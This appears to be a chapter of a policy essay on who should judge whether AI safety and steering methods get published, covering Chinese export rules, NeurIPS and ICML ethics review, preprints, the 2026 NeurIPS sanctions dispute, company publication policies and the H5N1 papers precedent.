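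The Chinese draft is clearer than American practice about hosted access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for software to send requests to a hosted model. The ministry's explanation also excludes apps and websites. A Chinese company could therefore let foreigners use a restricted model from abroad without an export licence. The US government briefly forbade Anthropic to do this.

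Open publication is the simplest legal way for a safety researcher in the United States or China to share a method with colleagues in the other country. A private exchange between an American and a Chinese laboratory could require checks under US law and, if the method is on the Chinese list, registration in China.

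## Who judges: authors, conferences, companies and governments

The law rarely settles whether to publish a safety method, so somebody has to use judgement. That could be the author, the conference that reviews the paper, the company that employs the author, or a government. A good judge would understand the method, decide before it spreads, gain nothing from either answer and let the author appeal. None of the four does well on every count:

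| | Understands the method? | Acts before it spreads? | Independent? | Can authors appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Better than anyone | Yes | No, because papers make careers | No need |
| Conference | Usually, though less so its political uses | Not if a preprint is already online | Partly, since its reviewers are also authors | They can reply to reviewers or go elsewhere |
| Company | Yes | Yes | No, because it has products to protect | Only inside the company |
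| Government | Best on weapons | Only if it funds the work or can legally stop it | Not on censorship | In court, if the courts are independent |

### Authors

Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities for *That's important, but* (2023). Nine of them worked mainly on AI. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Most thought about consequences only when a grant application or conference form required it, or after something had gone wrong.

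Some believed that good intentions made the exercise unnecessary. One said that since the research was meant to reduce a problem, "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences", and safety researchers could easily reason the same way. Another had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

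Several authors relied on their universities' institutional review boards, the committees that approve experiments on people. But these boards protect study participants, and a paper on steering chatbots may have none. US rules also bar the boards from considering wider effects on society.

The interviews also include an early check that worked, in which a doctoral student's supervisor turned down a project because it could have harmful uses. A conference or government could hardly have acted that soon. The sample is small and the researchers interviewed did not specialise in AI safety, but this case suggests that authors need someone else to question them before the work starts.

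### What authors wrote when they had to

In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. Some authors wrote only "Not applicable", while the statement in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 was 4,337 words long. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, and the rate was 25% for papers on theory but only 2% for those on applications.

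Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, and 80% of the statements contained at least one of the negative words. More worryingly, they cite a survey in which just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. NeurIPS had set no standard of quality, so authors had little reason to spend longer.

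The researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues also found such statements superficial, partly because authors think about them when writing the paper and not when designing the study. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its compulsory statement with a checklist that asks about societal impact and matters such as reproducibility.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) still uses a checklist, while ICML requires a statement:

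| | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| What authors must provide | A completed checklist, but no separate section on impact | An impact statement, which may be a standard sentence |
| Does discussing impact use up the page limit? | Yes | No |
| Who can flag a paper | Reviewers and area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers | The same |
| What ethics reviewers can do | Comment and suggest changes | The same |
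| Who can reject a paper on ethical grounds | The program chairs, in extreme cases | The same |

ICML lets authors use a standard sentence if the ethical implications of their work are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning. It states that the work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Ball and Hackemann object that this makes superficial answers easier and discourages reflection. The sentence does mean that someone who proves a minor theorem need not invent a risk. But someone who improves Constitutional AI could also use it, because the method's possible use for censorship is already a familiar risk.

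Suppose a researcher submits a method to ICML that makes chatbots follow long rulebooks more reliably. The ethics process would go like this:

1. The author writes an impact statement.
2. A reviewer notices that a censor could use the method and flags the paper under "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", a category that includes human rights.
3. The area chair decides whether to dismiss the flag, deal with it directly or send the paper to ethics review.
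4. Two ethics reviewers comment and, where possible, suggest how to reduce the risk. The area chair makes sure that the author acts on reasonable suggestions.
5. If the ethics reviewers think nothing can fix the problem, one of the ethics chairs gives a third opinion and the program chairs decide.

The paper would probably get no further than the third step. ICML's instructions to area chairs let them dismiss a flag if the scientific contribution "could equally apply to many other applications". ICML's *Research Ethics* likewise excuses authors from fully addressing speculative uses of general-purpose methods. These rules protect mathematicians from having to answer for every possible use of a theorem, but they also exempt general steering methods, which are useful to censors because they work with any target.

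NeurIPS has a stronger written principle in its code of ethics, which strongly discourages work that "could be used to deny people rights" to speech or freedom of conscience, among others. Read literally, this covers most steering methods. However, the code also expects submissions to include enough information for others to reproduce the results, so an author who withheld the training recipe to hinder censors would follow the first rule but might not meet the second.

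Reviewers can also act alone. On ICML's review form, "unaddressed ethical considerations" are grounds for the lowest score, so a worried reviewer could help get a paper rejected without it ever going to ethics review. The authors could reply, but nobody would count the rejection as an ethical one.

Authors at NeurIPS have a reasonable chance to respond, because they can read the ethics reviewers' comments and answer them. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS says it rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, and that in past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

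Neither conference appears to have published how many papers it flagged or rejected on ethical grounds in 2026. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) found that official information about such rejections was also limited in 2020. NeurIPS reasonably keeps flags confidential to protect authors, but it could publish totals without naming anyone. Figures do exist for a different kind of rejection. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken its rules on using AI to review other people's work.

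### Preprints

Both conferences let authors post a paper online before or during review. ICML set a deadline of 28 January 2026 for full papers and announced decisions on 30 April. An author who posted a preprint on the day of the deadline would have made the method public three months before the program chairs could reject the paper. Other developers reproduced DeepSeek's R1 in less time than that.

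Rejection would then leave the author with one fewer publication, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the method and might even draw attention to it.

Redaction has a similar weakness. To make reviewing more accountable, ICML now publishes the original submission of every accepted paper along with the final version. If ethics reviewers persuaded an author to remove a dangerous passage, readers could still find it in the original submission. ICML's instructions to authors list no exception for such cases.

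If conferences abolished preprints, researchers would lose an important way to establish who had an idea first and to get comments quickly. But conferences can still influence what authors do before they post a preprint. If ICML refused the standard impact statement sentence for any paper about controlling a model's behaviour and asked what the method would do if a censor chose the rules, authors would have to consider this before submitting, and some would do so before posting.

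### The dispute over sanctioned institutions

A conference must also obey the law of the country where it is based. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a government search tool. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the rule in effect excluded companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

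The China Association for Science and Technology quickly accused the organisers of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, and stopped funding researchers to attend. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned and that the China Computer Federation had urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed.

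NeurIPS apologised four days after releasing the handbook. In its statement on author eligibility, it said the search tool covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It corrected the link and the text, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found that the damage persisted, with some Chinese scientists declining invitations to help oversee reviewing.

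NeurIPS must still comply with US sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes researchers who would accept moving conferences out of the United States for this reason. It also reports that in 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries.

The rule restricted who could submit, whether or not their work was dangerous. But the dispute shows that a conference can do little about methods that are never submitted to it. If Chinese researchers moved to their own conferences, NeurIPS could not ask them about censorship, and it would lose reviewers who know how Chinese chatbots work.

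### Companies that review their own research

A company can stop its employees from posting a preprint, so it can control when research becomes public in a way that conferences cannot. Few companies publish detailed rules for doing this, and the rules that exist mostly concern capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. The start-up Conjecture published a policy in 2022 that sorts projects into secret, private and public. Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish research that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. None of these policies has a category for safety methods that might help a censor.

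Press reports describe less principled motives. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Reuters, December 2020) reported that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked some authors not to portray its technology negatively. *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (Financial Times, April 2025) cited current and former researchers who said Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and was reluctant to release work that competitors could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. A person close to the company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and routinely disclosed security flaws.

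The DeepMind embargo was openly commercial, at least according to those researchers. A company's reasons are harder to judge when it says it is withholding something for safety. It would keep a better steering method private whether it feared helping censors or helping competitors. Anthropic's explanation for redacting METR's report is ambiguous in the same way, because information that speeds up other developers could both increase risk and cause Anthropic to lose its lead.

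Outsiders can learn more from cases where safety and profit conflict, such as when a company releases a valuable safeguard to its competitors, as OpenAI did with its policy-reading classifiers, or publishes a failure of its own model. A company deserves less trust if it withholds its best methods for safety reasons but advertises them to customers, or if it always judges embarrassing results unsafe to publish.

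An outside reviewer with access to the complete paper could test the company's safety reason for withholding material. The reviewer would need to say publicly whether that reason is sound, even if the details stay secret. Employees would also need a way to appeal to someone who doesn't manage the product.

### The bird flu papers

Governments have judged dangerous research before, and the best-known case is flu research. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups, which submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

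The government referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of mostly outside experts. In December, the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back.

In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting of experts favoured full publication after a delay. They doubted that anyone could quickly set up a system for giving the withheld details only to people who needed them. At the end of March, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

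The revised text made it clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The board had also heard more about how knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. There was still no workable system for restricted sharing. Meanwhile, the government had adopted a policy of checking such research while funding it, instead of waiting for a finished paper.

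The board understood the science, gave reasons and changed its mind when it got new information. But it acted late, after Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Its independence was also in doubt. The NIH had paid for the research and provided the board's staff, and board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the outcome it did.

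The precedent supports reviewing work early and deciding who will receive the withheld details before redacting a paper. But it provides little evidence about whether a government would judge steering methods fairly, because no government wants a flu pandemic, so the board's interests and the public's were broadly the same.

### When the judge wants obedient models

A government may want a steering method for the same feature that makes it dangerous, as China's rules on political refusals and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggest. Ball and Hackemann warn that a state could widen the legal definition of harmful content on the pretext of national security. They also cite the Trump administration's pressure on American companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models.

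If such a government classified a steering method, safety teams and independent auditors would lose access to it. The government could keep using it, even though citizens would have more reason to fear its use than anyone else's. Because a tool that detects covert censorship could expose the government's own censorship, the government might also call publishing that tool dangerous.

A democratic government could sincerely want to keep a method from foreign censors. But it would also have a reason to keep it from foreign competitors, and the public could rarely tell which motive was behind a decision to restrict publication. Officials would find it harder to misuse this power if they had to give written reasons, meet a deadline and defend the decision in an independent court, though a dictatorship would accept none of these conditions.

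Governments are much better placed to judge a paper that contains instructions for making a weapon. They employ people with classified knowledge of weapons, and they share the public's interest in keeping the instructions secret. So it makes sense for governments to have a say over hazardous details but not over general methods for controlling a model's output.

### Who each side would put in charge

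People who favour publishing all alignment research would let authors decide whether to publish, though they might still want an outside body to check that a paper doesn't reveal how to make AI systems more capable.

Supporters of selective publication need someone to assess research before the preprint is posted. The author would make the first assessment, and a small outside panel that includes people who study censorship would check it. The panel should also be able to recommend publication, because a panel that can only object will tend to withhold too much. Conferences would then check that authors had considered misuse, and governments would deal only with hazards such as weapons.

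People who think almost any alignment idea could be dangerous would prefer research organisations to decide privately what to publish, under rules like Conjecture's. This is fast and leaks little information, but outsiders can't correct mistakes they don't hear about.

Ball and Hackemann worry most about governments and companies, so their position implies that neither should make the final decision and that independent auditors should have a larger role. Someone who mainly fears an AI takeover might accept more company control, as long as research on shutting down and correcting AI systems still reached every developer.

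### Signs that a judge is failing

**Routine statements.** If most papers on steering use ICML's standard sentence for impact statements, their authors are probably not considering misuse. Anyone can check how many do, because accepted papers are public. A short statement can still be good. Two sentences that name a likely misuser and explain what the method adds are more useful than a page about benefits to society.

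**Unexplained refusals.** Whoever decides to withhold a method can usually say what kind of harm it would cause, who would cause it and when the decision will be reviewed, without revealing how the method works. If a company or ministry gives only "safety" or "security" as its reason, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the public or itself.

A judge who has ruled on many methods over several years and never reversed a decision is probably not reviewing past decisions, especially since the reason for withholding a method disappears once censors have it. The biosecurity board changed its recommendation within about three months, and NeurIPS corrected its sanctions rule in four days. Both reversals were embarrassing, but they showed that evidence and complaints could change a decision.
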